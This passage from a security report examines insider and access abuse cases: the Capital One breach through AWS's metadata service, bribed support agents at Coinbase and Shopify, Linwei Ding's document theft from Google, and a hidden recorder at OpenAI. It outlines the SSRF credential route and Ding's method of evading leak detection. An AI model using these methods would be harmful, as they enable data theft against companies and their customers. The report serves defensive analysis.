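Under that division, the breach was Capital One's fault. American Banker's *Capital One systems breached by Seattle woman, U.S. says* reported that, at the time of the arrest, an AWS spokesman said nobody had reached the data through a breach or vulnerability in AWS systems. In a letter to Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon on 13 August, Stephen Schmidt, the head of security at AWS, blamed the misconfigured firewall and added that Capital One had set permissions that were "likely broader than intended", according to CyberScoop's *Amazon Web Services finds no ‘significant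 issues’ at other companies*. At the trial, Capital One's deputy head of information security, Michael Fisk, agreed that the bank had misconfigured the firewall.

In August 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined Capital One $80 million. The OCC (2020) said that the bank had failed to assess the risks properly before moving significant operations to the cloud and had been slow to correct the problems, though it gave the bank credit for notifying customers and repairing the damage. The failures dated back to 2015, and the bank's internal auditors had missed "numerous weaknesses", according to Fortune's *Capital One is fined $80 million for huge data breach* (2020). Capital One also set aside $190 million to settle a class action by customers.

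The penalty addressed only the bank's conduct, but Wyden thought Amazon was partly to blame. In a letter quoted by Compliance Alliance, he argued that if several organisations make similar configuration errors, people should ask whether "the underlying technology needs to be made safer". The number of Thompson's victims supports his argument. Schmidt had told Wyden that AWS was unaware of "any other noteworthy" compromises of its customers, CIO Dive reported, but the court later counted at least 30 entities that had lost data. Capital One was also unusually well equipped, with 700 security staff and a budget in the hundreds of millions of dollars. If it could make this mistake and fail to notice, a small company would have had much less chance of avoiding it.

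On 24 October 2019, Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren asked the FTC to investigate whether Amazon had broken the law on unfair business practices. In *Wyden and Warren to FTC*, Wyden's office quotes them as saying that Amazon "knew, or should have known" that AWS was vulnerable to SSRF, and that its competitors had dealt with the threat years earlier. According to CIO Dive, the senators wrote in their letter that Google and Microsoft had mandatory protections, that a researcher had publicly demonstrated the attack in 2014, and that another had warned AWS in August 2018 and recommended similar precautions.

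Amazon called the letter "baseless" and a publicity stunt by opportunistic politicians. According to Law Street Media, the company said SSRF was only one of many steps Thompson took after getting past the firewall. The FTC does not appear to have announced any action against Amazon over the breach.

Amazon's answer is true but incomplete. SSRF was one step among several, but it was how Thompson got the credentials, and she could not have copied the files without them. The theft depended on the first three failures in the table, and the other two only delayed its discovery:

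| Failure | Who was responsible | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| The firewall forwarded outsiders' requests | Capital One | Correct configuration |
| The metadata service answered requests without a password | AWS | An extra check before it released credentials |
| The firewall's role could open card applications | Capital One | Narrower permissions |
| Unusual commands went unnoticed in the logs | Capital One | An alert when the role listed folders |
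| The warning in May led nowhere | AWS passed it on, Capital One looked into it | A closer check of the address in the note |

Capital One was responsible for most of these failures and knew its own systems best, so it bears more of the blame. But Amazon could protect every customer who made the same mistake with one change to the metadata service, while Capital One could fix only its own firewall.

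### Amazon's change to the credential service

AWS made such a change in November 2019, when it announced a second version of the metadata service in *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities*. Software on the machine must first ask for a secret token and then present it with each request for credentials. Getting the token requires an uncommon type of web request, and AWS had found that the vast majority of misconfigured firewalls would not forward that type. AWS also limited how far the reply containing the token can travel, so that by default it cannot leave the machine.

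In the office example, a caller would first need a password, and could get one only through a kind of call that a badly set up switchboard almost never connects.

The announcement does not mention Capital One, but PortSwigger's *‘Belt and suspenders’ protections added to metadata services* noted that the new version guarded against the kind of error behind the breach. AWS maintained that the old version was "fully secure" and presented the new one as an additional layer. That claim is hard to reconcile with the breach unless "secure" assumes that customers make no mistakes, which was Wyden's objection.

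The new version would probably have stopped Thompson, but only if Capital One had also turned off the old one. AWS left both on by default and let customers choose. A company that misses an error in its firewall may well also fail to change this setting. InfoQ (2023) reported that AWS would enable only the new version by default on new types of machine.

Customers have moved over slowly. Datadog Security Labs, part of a company that sells monitoring software, found that 21% of the AWS machines it examined enforced the new version in 2023 and 32% in 2024. By 2025, six years after the breach, the share had reached about half, with older machines lagging behind, according to Tafani-Dereeper in *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study*. The other half could still release credentials the old way. These figures come from a single vendor, so they may not be typical of all AWS customers.

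Schmidt told Wyden in August 2019 that AWS would also scan public internet addresses for customers' firewalls, much as Thompson's script had done, and warn the owners of any that were misconfigured.

### Whether this was an insider case

Writers have not agreed on how to classify the breach. SecureWorld (2019) called Thompson a "former AWS insider". Dissent, the pseudonymous editor of DataBreaches.Net, filed *Alleged Capital One hacker released from federal custody* (2019) under "Hack" and *Hacker in Massive Capitol One Data Breach Gets Probation* (2022) under "Insider".

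The case for calling her an insider rests on what she could have learned at AWS. She had worked on S3, the service that held the files she later copied, and she specifically targeted AWS customers. An engineer there would have understood how a role gave access to stored files, and that knowledge probably helped her.

But there is no evidence that she needed what she learned at AWS. The attack had been public knowledge since the demonstration in 2014, the year before she joined, and ordinary customers use the same commands to list and copy files. She also searched millions of addresses to find her victims, which suggests she had no inside information about which customers were vulnerable. Friends had considered her an exceptionally capable programmer since she was a teenager, so she might well have managed the same attack without working at AWS.

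Paige Thompson's lawyers argued that anyone could have found the weakness and obtained the credentials. This supported their defence that a company which leaves its system open may have authorised people to enter it. Amazon also had reason to play down her old job, because a former employee's use of inside knowledge would have been embarrassing. Although neither side was neutral, the technical evidence supports the view that the breach did not require inside knowledge.

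Prosecutors also treated her as an outside hacker, charging her under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act with entering Capital One's computers "without authorization". One of them, Jessica Manca, compared Capital One to someone who drops a set of house keys, since whoever finds the keys can get in but has no permission to enter. The FBI's complaint mentions her time at AWS only as a line on the résumé that helped agents identify her.

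Thompson never testified about what she had learned at AWS, so nobody can rule out that her job gave her the idea or saved her time. However, the evidence shows that she used no Amazon account, tool or permission. The breach therefore differs from the cases at Twitter, Ring and Cisco, where people abused access that came with their jobs, and it counts as an insider case only under CISA's broad definition.

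The Cisco and Capital One cases call for different remedies. Cisco could have stopped its former engineer by removing his access when he left. But even if AWS had closed all of Thompson's accounts in 2016, reviewed every staff lookup and required two people to approve each one, she would still have got into Capital One's storage. Providers therefore have to design services that are safe even against people who understand them well. Customers have to limit what each role can open, because the next person to find a badly configured firewall may never have worked for the provider.

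## Support staff and contractors who sold access, 2019–2025

An outsider who can't get in through a badly configured firewall can pay someone who already has a login. Between 2019 and 2025, people working for Trend Micro, Shopify and Coinbase sold customers' records, and someone inside CrowdStrike gave hackers pictures of his screen. Most of the buyers were criminals who wanted to defraud the company's customers, often by posing as the company, but the Saudi official who cultivated Twitter's staff wanted to identify critics.

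### Trend Micro and Shopify

In early August 2019, the antivirus company Trend Micro learned that criminals were phoning some of its home customers and posing as its support staff. The callers knew enough to make the company suspect a leak. At the end of October, it established that an employee had sold the data, according to a company statement. The records came from a customer-support database and included names, email addresses, some telephone numbers, and support ticket numbers, which could make a caller sound like company staff. They did not include payment details.

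The company estimated that 68,000 people were affected, less than 1% of its 12 million home customers. It had dismissed the employee but had not identified the buyer. It said the employee had used "fraudulent means" to get into the database, so the employee's job may not have included that access. If so, the case resembles Ruiz's break-ins at Yahoo more than the later sales at Shopify and Coinbase.

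Shopify runs online shops for other businesses. In September 2020, it announced that two members of its support team had taken customers' transaction records from fewer than 200 merchants. The records included names, addresses and order details but no complete card numbers, according to Shopify's *What happened in the recent data incident*. One of the merchants, the cosmetics retailer 100% Pure, told its customers that hackers had obtained the records on 15 September, Claims Journal (2020) reported. Henn (2020) instead gave a period from 15 August to 15 September.

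In 2021, a grand jury indicted a California man, Tassilo Heinrich, on charges of paying two workers in Portugal and the Philippines for data. They allegedly sent it to him as screenshots or Google Drive links. According to The Verge's account of the indictment, he resold the data to fraudsters and used it to set up copies of merchants' shops. Prosecutors did not charge the two workers at that point.

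The number of merchants greatly understates the number of people affected, because each merchant has its own customers. One of the merchants was Ledger, a French company that sells devices for storing cryptocurrency. Two employees of TaskUs, a Texas company that supplies support workers to technology firms, helped a California man obtain the details of over 270,000 Ledger customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ledger, Shopify Get Data Breach Suit Trimmed Over Crypto Wallet* (2024). The buyer was probably Heinrich. Ledger's list was more useful to a fraudster than a cosmetics shop's, because nearly everyone on it probably owned cryptocurrency.

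Bloomberg Law dates the leak of Ledger's data to May 2020, and the customers' complaint refers to a breach in July, according to The Fashion Law's *Ledger Breach Leaves Shopify Facing Another Crypto-Focused Class Action*. Both dates are before 15 August, so if either is right and the same workers were responsible, they sold records for longer than the month in Henn's account.

### Coinbase's support agents in India

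Coinbase, the largest US cryptocurrency exchange, had used TaskUs for customer support since 2017. In a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission, Coinbase (2025) said an extortionist had emailed it on 11 May 2025, claiming to hold customers' records. The sender appeared to have paid several support workers outside the United States to collect the records. The workers could see names, addresses, phone numbers, images of passports and driving licences, account balances and transaction histories, but could not move customers' money.

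With the stolen details, a caller could pose convincingly as Coinbase and persuade a customer to transfer funds. In its public statement *Protecting Our Customers*, Coinbase (2025) refused to pay the $20 million ransom and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to the criminals' arrest and conviction. It also promised to reimburse customers whom the callers had tricked. The theft affected more than 69,000 people, and Coinbase put the likely cost at $180 million to $400 million. Infosecurity Magazine's *TaskUs Employees Behind Coinbase Breach, US Court Filing Alleges* reports that customers suing TaskUs allege that some customers hired bodyguards because they feared kidnapping. The article calls the plaintiffs "prosecutors", but this is a civil suit and its claims remain unproven.

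In the months before the email, Coinbase's monitoring detected workers opening records without a business need. Coinbase dismissed them and warned the affected customers, but it concluded only after the email that the incidents belonged to one campaign. Customers' lawyers say that Coinbase and TaskUs knew of the theft in January, according to Blockworks' *Coinbase data breach victims mull legal strategy*. Both accounts may be largely true, since a company can catch several dishonest workers without realising that they share a buyer.

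Coinbase dates the theft to December 2024, but Weiss (2025) reports in *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers* that the lawsuit claims Ashita Mishra, a TaskUs employee in Indore, began selling records in September. It also claims that she and an accomplice recruited colleagues. She allegedly photographed her screen as many as 200 times a day. Weiss could not find contact details for her, so her account is missing from the public record.

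Indian police arrested a former Coinbase support agent in Hyderabad in December 2025, according to ARY News' *Coinbase support agent arrested in India for aiding hackers in data breach* (2025), which did not name the suspect. Coinbase dismissed a contractor who had improperly opened the records of about 30 customers in 2025. TechRadar's *Coinbase reveals insider breach did take place, customer info compromised* raised the possibility of a bribe, but nobody has confirmed one.

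### What a photograph cost and what it could earn

According to the lawsuit, the price of the Coinbase data was $200 a picture. *Inside the $400 million Coinbase breach* (Weiss and Roberts, 2025) quotes an unnamed source who said TaskUs paid its workers in India $500 to $700 a month. At those wages, one photograph was worth between a quarter and a half of a month's pay, and two hundred in a day would have brought in $40,000, or about five to seven years' pay. The technology writer Molly White cites reports that the agents earned less than $5,000 a year, which would make the gap wider.

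The lawsuit estimates the bribes at $500,000 or more, according to a news story carried by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, which raises doubts about how often the buyers paid $200 for a photograph. At that price, $500,000 would buy 2,500 photographs, yet Mishra's phone allegedly held data on more than 10,000 customers. Perhaps one photograph showed several customers, the buyers did not pay for every photograph, or the estimate is far too low.

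Even at $200 per customer, the highest plausible price, records on 69,000 customers would have cost the buyers $13.8 million, less than the $20 million they demanded from Coinbase. They could also take money from the customers directly. In a separate case, prosecutors accuse Ronald Spektor, a 23-year-old in Brooklyn, of taking $16 million from Coinbase customers by impersonating its support staff. ARY News does not report that he used the stolen records, but the charge shows how much a single impersonator might take.

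Someone who claimed to be one of the hackers told Weiss and Roberts that his team bribed the agents, then passed the data to impersonation specialists and split the proceeds with them. Two security researchers found him credible.

Higher wages would have narrowed the gap between pay and bribes but not closed it. Doubling the pay of the 226 people who worked for Coinbase at the Indore centre would have cost roughly $1.6 million a year, under 1% of Coinbase's lowest estimate of the damage. But each photograph would still have sold for about five days' wages, and the buyers could have afforded to offer more.

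### Sellers who were not low-paid support agents

CrowdStrike, a US security company, dismissed an insider in October 2025 after finding that he had shared pictures of his screen. The case became public in November, when the hacking group Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters posted internal screenshots on Telegram. CrowdStrike said that nobody had breached its systems and that its customers remained protected (Paganini, 2025, *CrowdStrike denies breach after insider sent internal screenshots to hackers*).

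Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters claimed to have paid a CrowdStrike insider $25,000 for material that included screenshots and single sign-on cookies, small files that prove to a company's systems that a user has already logged in. A valid cookie can let its holder in without a password, which makes it much more useful than a screenshot. According to Expert Insights' *CrowdStrike Fires Insider After Screenshots Sold To Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters*, the hackers tried to pass off the screenshots as evidence of a break-in through another company's software, so their claim about the price is poor evidence. CrowdStrike did not tell reporters whether the man was an employee or a contractor, though Unit 42, the research arm of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, describes him as an employee.

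Angelo Martino worked for DigitalMint, negotiating with ransomware gangs, which lock companies' computers and demand payment, on behalf of their victims. In April 2026, the Justice Department announced that he had pleaded guilty to a felony. According to Lyngaas (2026), in *The ‘groundbreaking’ case of the cyber experts who allegedly broke bad*, prosecutors said that in 2023 he told a gang his clients' negotiating positions in return for a share of ransoms totalling at least $25 million from a nonprofit and a financial firm. DigitalMint said it had known nothing about this.

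Martino allegedly built up assets of at least $10 million. Low pay makes a small bribe attractive, but it cannot explain his case.

| Case | Seller | Payment to the seller | Customers affected | How it came to light | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend Micro, 2019 | Employee, job undisclosed | Undisclosed | 68,000 | Scam calls | Undisclosed |
| Shopify, 2020 | Two support workers | Undisclosed | Customers of under 200 merchants | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
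| Coinbase, 2024–2025 | Outsourced support agents | $200 a picture (alleged) | More than 69,000 | Monitoring, then a ransom demand | $180–400 million (estimate) |
| CrowdStrike, 2025 | Employee or contractor | $25,000 (hackers' claim) | None, says the company | Internal investigation | Undisclosed |
| DigitalMint, 2023 | Ransom negotiator | Share of the ransoms | At least two clients | Criminal investigation | At least $25 million in ransoms |

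### Why an outsourcer's staff are harder to vet and watch

When a provider hires an outsourcer, the outsourcer recruits and supervises the workers, while the provider gives them logins and may know little else about them. Each company therefore sees only part of what a worker does. Coinbase could see which accounts a support agent opened, but agents open accounts all day, and photographing the screen with a phone leaves no trace in a log. A supervisor at its outsourcer, TaskUs, could have seen the phone but would not necessarily have known which accounts the agent had a reason to open.

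This arrangement works only if the supervisors are honest. The lawsuit, citing a former employee, alleges that team leaders and operations managers joined the scheme. It also alleges that TaskUs dismissed all 226 workers in January 2025 because it could not tell who was involved, and in February fired the human resources team investigating the matter. TaskUs calls the allegations "entirely without merit" and says it found only two employees who stole data.

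The mass dismissal is hard to explain if only two people were involved in the theft, unless TaskUs acted out of caution or Coinbase no longer wanted the team. Both companies have an interest in who is blamed. TaskUs may lose other clients if it admits to a wide conspiracy, while Coinbase would prefer the fault to lie with a supplier. TaskUs has alleged, without giving details, that Coinbase employees were also involved.

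Providers can check an outsourcer's record. Ledger's customers had already accused TaskUs of failing to protect their data, and in *Baton v. Ledger SAS* the court allowed a negligence claim against the company to proceed. A 2022 suit over the Ledger breach ended in 2025 with a settlement for an undisclosed sum, Blockworks reported. Coinbase kept using TaskUs until after its own breach. An accusation in a lawsuit might not justify dropping a supplier, but it was a good reason to check closely how TaskUs supervised the people who handled Coinbase's records.

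Outsourcing also complicates compensation. Coinbase's user agreement sends many disputes to private arbitration, which is probably part of why one group of lawyers sued TaskUs instead. *TaskUs Trims Claims From Coinbase Breach Suit* (Perera, 2026) reports that a federal judge in New York dismissed part of that case in July 2026.

### Data-centre technicians and hired hands

Data-centre technicians handle machines belonging to many companies, and operators also offer "remote hands", workers who do physical jobs for tenants whose own engineers are elsewhere. There seems to be no well-documented public case of either kind of worker stealing a tenant's data, though a small local court case could easily have escaped wider notice.

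Marquavious Britt worked for seven weeks in 2019 as a server support technician at an Atlanta company that ran computer systems for other businesses. He allegedly offered access to its cloud servers on a criminal forum for $600 in bitcoin, and the FBI arrested him in a sting, according to MSSP Alert's *FBI Arrests Former MSP Employee for Peddling Cloud Server Admin Access*. The $600 equaled the price of three of the Coinbase photographs, but the Coinbase buyers already had a profitable use for what they bought, while Britt was advertising to strangers who could not know what the servers held.

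Other people who handle hardware have stolen it. Nikhil Parekh, a driver for the equipment-disposal company Wisetek, pleaded guilty to stealing devices during disposal jobs in 2023, including sensitive ones from the federal government. He and others resold them (Staub, 2025, *ITAD employee admits to stealing and reselling devices*). Thefts at data centres may have nothing to do with data. In August 2026, police in Virginia arrested three men over the theft of about $100,000 worth of copper wire from a data-centre construction site (Oladimeji, 2026, *Three Men Arrested For Stealing Copper Wire From Virginia Data Center*).

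Data theft by technicians may be rare. Even where disks are not encrypted, a technician may not know what a particular machine stores, while a support agent can look up a customer by name. But the absence of known cases is weak evidence that such theft is rare, because several of the sales described here surfaced only when the buyers used what they had bought. Trend Micro's customers received scam calls, and an extortionist wrote to Coinbase. A competitor or government that paid a technician to copy a disk would have good reason to keep the theft secret, and the tenant might never learn about it.

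## Theft and spying cases at AI companies, 2022–2026

No public case has shown an AI developer's employee, or a technician at its cloud provider, stealing the weights of an advanced model. The closest cases involve other secrets. Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, copied documents about the chips and data-centre systems Google uses to train its models. xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, accused a departing engineer of taking confidential files. Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, a former OpenAI engineer, of hiding a recorder in a room where the company's executives met. He has pleaded not guilty.

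Ding's case is the best established, because a jury convicted him on all 14 counts in January 2026. Alfozan's trial is due to start in January 2027, and the claims against the xAI engineer come from a civil suit.

### The notes on Linwei Ding's laptop

Ding joined Google in 2019 and wrote software for the machines in its data centres. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to his personal Google Cloud account. The documents described the chips Google designs for AI, its machines built around graphics processors, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. A competitor could have used the documents to build a better data centre for training its own models, but they did not contain any of Google's models.

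According to the indictment, Ding copied the contents of internal files into Apple Notes on his company MacBook, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded them from Google's network. Prosecutors said this helped him avoid immediate detection.

The method probably worked because leak-prevention software often identifies a confidential file by its name, its label or a digital fingerprint of its contents, and text pasted into a note becomes a new document with none of these. The destination may not have looked suspicious either, since Google's engineers have many legitimate reasons to send data to Google Cloud. Software that compared passages of text could still have found a match, but such checks are slower and raise more false alarms.

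The first upload Google noticed was a later, smaller one, which Ding sent to a second personal account on 2 December 2023 while he was in China. When an investigator questioned him, he said he had wanted a record of his own work, and on 8 December he signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential material in his possession. He did not mention the 2,000 pages he had uploaded earlier.

Ding had also not told Google that he was running a company in Shanghai called Zhisuan, which planned to build computing systems for training AI models. He resigned on 26 December. Three days later, Google learned that he had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investors' conference in Beijing the month before. Google suspended his access, locked his laptop remotely and searched his network activity history, which revealed the uploads that had begun 19 months earlier. Security footage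 then showed that a colleague had been scanning Ding's badge at the entrance to a Google building in the United States, which made him appear to be at work while he was in China.

Google therefore already had the records it needed when it questioned Ding in early December. If it had searched them that week, it would probably have found the earlier uploads before he acted on them. The Justice Department said after the verdict that he had downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, which was after he signed the statement. The investigator may understandably have thought that one small upload with a plausible explanation didn't justify a full search, but a search would have taken little effort, and Ding had already broken the rules once.

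At the trial, Ding's lawyers argued that the documents could not be trade secrets because thousands of Google employees could open them. The jury rejected the argument. Still, Ding did not need privileged access to any system. His job allowed him to read the documents, but not to take them where he did.

### xAI's suit against a departing engineer

In August 2025, xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its early engineers, in federal court in California. The company alleged that in July he had copied confidential files from his work laptop to a personal storage account, shortly before he resigned to take a job at OpenAI. It also alleged that he had renamed and compressed files and deleted his browser history to hide the copying. xAI said it had discovered the copying in August, when staff reviewed its security software logs, and that Li had admitted in a meeting with his lawyer present that he took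 files.

A judge issued a temporary order in September 2025 that required Li to hand over his devices and accounts for inspection and barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. Such an order protects the files while a case continues and does not decide whether the allegations are true.

xAI sued OpenAI itself later that month, alleging that it had recruited xAI's staff to obtain their former employer's secrets. The judge dismissed that suit in February 2026, with permission to file an amended version, because xAI had not adequately alleged misconduct by OpenAI. Neither suit had reached a trial by then.

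xAI described the files Li allegedly took in broad terms, as technology that could give a competitor an advantage over its products, and did not publicly claim that they included weights. Its complaint also describes an engineer copying from his own work laptop, so it contains no clear allegation that he used privileged access to xAI's servers. Compared with Google, xAI appears to have found the copying quickly, within about three weeks.

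### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The device was a thumb-sized circuit board with a microphone and a memory card, a model that sells for $24 on Amazon, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man*.

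Only executives and their assistants could book the room. They used it for leadership meetings and for briefings with government officials and business partners. Alfozan had worked at OpenAI since July 2025 and had no authority to use the room or attend those meetings.

The FBI's early evidence against Alfozan was circumstantial, as shown in Gioino's (2026) account of its affidavit, *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*. The room had no camera when the device was put there, but cameras elsewhere in the offices recorded Alfozan near it on ten days in September, including for more than four hours on 28 September. Someone compiled the device's firmware, the software that runs on its board, that same day.

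Agents also had two sets of chatbot records. About six weeks before the device was installed, Alfozan had allegedly asked an internal OpenAI assistant which meeting rooms held six or more people and where the company usually met external partners. Between 24 and 30 September, someone used a chatbot account linked to his wife to design a recorder that could run continuously, let someone listen live and encrypt its memory card. The FBI tied these prompts to Alfozan partly because the chatbot had referred to his own account. Prosecutors have not charged his wife.

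After the discovery, OpenAI put a camera in the room. On 5 October it filmed Alfozan checking behind the television, and on the same day security staff searched a bag he had left in a printer room. They found his wallet, his identity card and a second recording board, which they removed. He collected the bag the next day and complained that someone had stolen cash, headphones and other things from it, but did not list the board. Agents arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him.

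OpenAI said it used its own AI product to work out where the device came from and who planted it, but did not say how. It has also not said whether the questions about meeting rooms raised any alarm in August. They probably did not, since new and old employees alike ask such an assistant where meetings take place. Logs of system access would not have shown the recorder. Staff found it in a routine check of the rooms, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*.

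### Why the filings give two days and three weeks

In October, the FBI estimated that the device had been in place since about 28 September, two days before staff found it. The agent could not say whether it had recorded anything, because OpenAI had not been able to recover or decrypt any file on the card. In November, prosecutors gave a very different account of how long the recording had lasted.

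They wrote in a filing on 23 November that they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer, including dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI "throughout September 2026", according to a Bloomberg report that The Straits Times published as *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). The Financial Times, which also saw the court documents, reported more than 160 hours of audio. Antena 3 in Romania and Omni's *Open AI-ingenjör hade 160 timmar inspelat material* in Sweden repeated that figure. Antena 3 added that Alfozan allegedly recorded the meetings within three weeks.

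The dates differ because the October date is OpenAI's estimate of when someone installed the one device it had found, while the November claim rests on files that investigators found on Alfozan's computer, which the FBI did not describe in October. A recorder running continuously from the start of 28 September to the end of 30 September would have produced at most 72 hours of audio, so if the November figure is right, most of the audio must come from earlier recordings.

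Alfozan could have made those recordings with another device, or with the same one if he had removed it and put it back. Either explanation would fit his presence near the room on ten days, the second board in his bag, and the prompts, which mention a second and a third unit and a way to download recordings. But those prompts date from the last week of September, so they cannot explain a recorder that was running in the first half of the month. He might have used an earlier version of the board or an ordinary phone. None of the reports on the filings settles this.

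It is also unclear how much of the audio comes from OpenAI. Prosecutor Nick Parker told the court that investigators had found 540 recordings on one device, dozens of them of meetings at the company, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. 160 hours over three working weeks would be more than ten hours a day. Either the device recorded long silences, or much of the audio came from somewhere other than the conference room.

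Prosecutors said that Alfozan kept AI-generated transcripts of some recordings, and that he had "meticulously categorised" the files by date and given them names that described their contents. He appeared to have uploaded some of the files to Dropbox. His phone held a photograph of a document marked confidential, which seemed to set out the terms of a partnership between OpenAI and another company. Antena 3 reported that at least one recording captured a meeting with representatives of a foreign government.

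### The Saudi contacts and the defence's answer

Prosecutors say that while Alfozan was making the recordings, he was in frequent contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). They also say he was in contact with Saudi communications ministry officials, including the minister, Abdullah Alswaha, in August and September.

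According to Antena 3's summary of earlier filings, Alfozan repeatedly asked OpenAI's Codex tool about the company's dealings with that ministry and with Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund. When ministry officials visited OpenAI on 9 September, he allegedly looked for information about the visit and later tried to find out what had happened at the meeting, including from internal messages.

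The FBI also noticed that Alfozan, his wife and a third family member had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia. After his arrest, his wife and infant son flew there in business class on tickets that a Saudi military official had bought, according to prosecutors quoted in CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026).

Alfozan's lawyers say he has "no special or covert ties to the Saudi government" and has cooperated with investigators, including by giving them access to his phone. They describe him as a tinkerer whose curiosity went too far. His first lawyer, William Pernik, said the family had booked the flight in advance and asked people not to draw conclusions from his client's nationality. He also noted that prosecutors had charged Alfozan under a law on secret recording, not with acting as a foreign agent.

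Many of the contacts have an innocent explanation. Alfozan was the only Saudi employee at OpenAI, the Saudi press had praised him as a technology pioneer, and the minister had taken part in a round table Alfozan hosted in San Francisco. He was also a venture partner at an investment firm in Riyadh and had spoken on a podcast about going home one day to work in the Saudi technology industry. Someone in that position would probably know officials. The tickets are harder to explain, but a friend or relative in the military might have paid for them.

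The alleged recordings fit the defence's account less well, because someone testing a gadget has little reason to transcribe dozens of his employer's meetings and label them by subject. But the labelling does not show whom the files were for, and the evidence on that point is much weaker than in the Twitter case, where investigators found payments to one employee and an official's note that matched what the other had looked up. The reports on the filings against Alfozan mention neither a payment nor anyone who received a recording.

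In the week before the bail hearing on 24 November, prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent, according to The Times of Israel. At the hearing, however, Parker said that investigators had certainly found trade-secret material on his computer. The indictment of 27 October charges him only with intercepting conversations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026). His current lawyer, David Rizk, expects most or all of the government's concerns to prove "illusory".

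OpenAI said in October that it had "no indications" of Alfozan "inappropriately accessing or exfiltrating model weights, source code, or customer data". The company said this before prosecutors described the files on his computer, and it has an interest in reassuring customers. But the later reports do not contradict the statement, since they mention audio, transcripts and photographs.

The main act in the case involved no privileged access to a computer system. Alfozan's job let him enter the building and query OpenAI's internal tools, but whoever planted the recorder only needed to reach the back of a television.

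### Weights that did get out

The known leaks of model weights since 2022 did not come from the developers' own staff. In October 2022, outsiders broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, which offers AI writing and image tools, and copies of its image models soon circulated online.

Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA language models to approved researchers in February 2023. About a week later, someone posted a link to a copy on the message board 4chan. Nobody has publicly identified the person. They may not have worked for Meta, since every approved researcher could download the files.

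The leak of a model from the French developer Mistral is the closest case to insider theft of weights. In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a language model to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and people noticed that its answers closely resembled those of a Mistral model. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed the connection and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer that had received early access. The copy was a compressed version of an older model, so the damage was probably small. The employee worked for neither Mistral nor its cloud provider, but could publish the weights because the customer had them on its own systems.

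ByteDance dismissed an intern in 2024 for interfering with the training of an AI model. The company said he had used his access to its training systems to spoil the model, maliciously disrupting a research team's work, but that its commercial models were unaffected. It did not accuse him of taking a model. It later sued him for damages. Of these cases, this is the clearest example of someone using access to live AI systems against an employer, although the details come from the company.

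| Case | What the person took or did | Access used | Privileged system access? | Weights taken? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, 2022 | Source code and image models | Break-in from outside | No | Yes |
| Google, 2022–2023 (convicted) | Over 2,000 pages on chips and data-centre systems | Documents open to many staff | No | No |
| Meta, 2023 | LLaMA models | Probably a researcher's approved copy | No | Yes |
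| Mistral, 2024 | A compressed older model | Copy held by a customer | Unknown | Yes |
| ByteDance, 2024 (company's account) | Disrupted the training of a model | Training systems | Probably | No |
| xAI, 2025 (alleged) | Confidential files | Work laptop | None clearly alleged | None publicly alleged |
| OpenAI, 2026 (alleged) | Recordings of meetings and a photographed document | Hidden recorder | No | No sign, says OpenAI |

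If cloud company staff had stolen a developer's model weights, the theft might have stayed private. Data breach laws generally require companies to notify people whose personal data has leaked, but weights are not normally personal data, so the developer might not have had to tell its customers.

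## How the abuses were detected and how long they went unnoticed

The cases that became public allow a comparison of who noticed the abuse and how long that took.

The table orders 13 of the abuses by time to discovery. This is the time from the first known abusive act until the provider or the victim learned that something was wrong, even if they did not know who was responsible. Only the Capital One figure is based on exact start and end dates, and the others are approximate. The last column gives the date when the public learned that a current or former staff member was involved.

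| Case | First known abusive act | Discovery | Who noticed | Time to discovery | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, deletion | 24 September 2018 | Presumably the same day | Users who lost the service | Presumably hours | July 2020 |
| Opexus, deletion | 18 February 2025 | Presumably the same day | Unclear; systems failed | Presumably hours | 2025 |
| xAI, copying (alleged) | July 2025 | August 2025 | The company, from security logs | About 3 weeks | August 2025 |
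| OpenAI, recording (alleged) | September 2026 | 30 September 2026 | Staff checking the room | About 3 to 4 weeks | October 2026 |
| Shopify, copying | About 15 August 2020 | September 2020 | Undisclosed | Up to about 6 weeks | September 2020 |
| Ubiquiti, copying | December 2020 | By January 2021 | The company, means undisclosed | Up to about 2 months | December 2021 |
| Ring, watching videos | June 2017 | August 2017 | A colleague | Up to about 3 months | 2023 |
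| Google, reading accounts | Spring 2010 or earlier | By July 2010 | Victims' parents | Months | September 2010 |
| Capital One, copying | 12 March 2019 | 17 July 2019 | An outsider the culprit had messaged | 127 days | 29 July 2019 |
| Twitter, reading accounts | May 2015 | Late 2015 | Someone outside the company | About 6 months | October 2018 |
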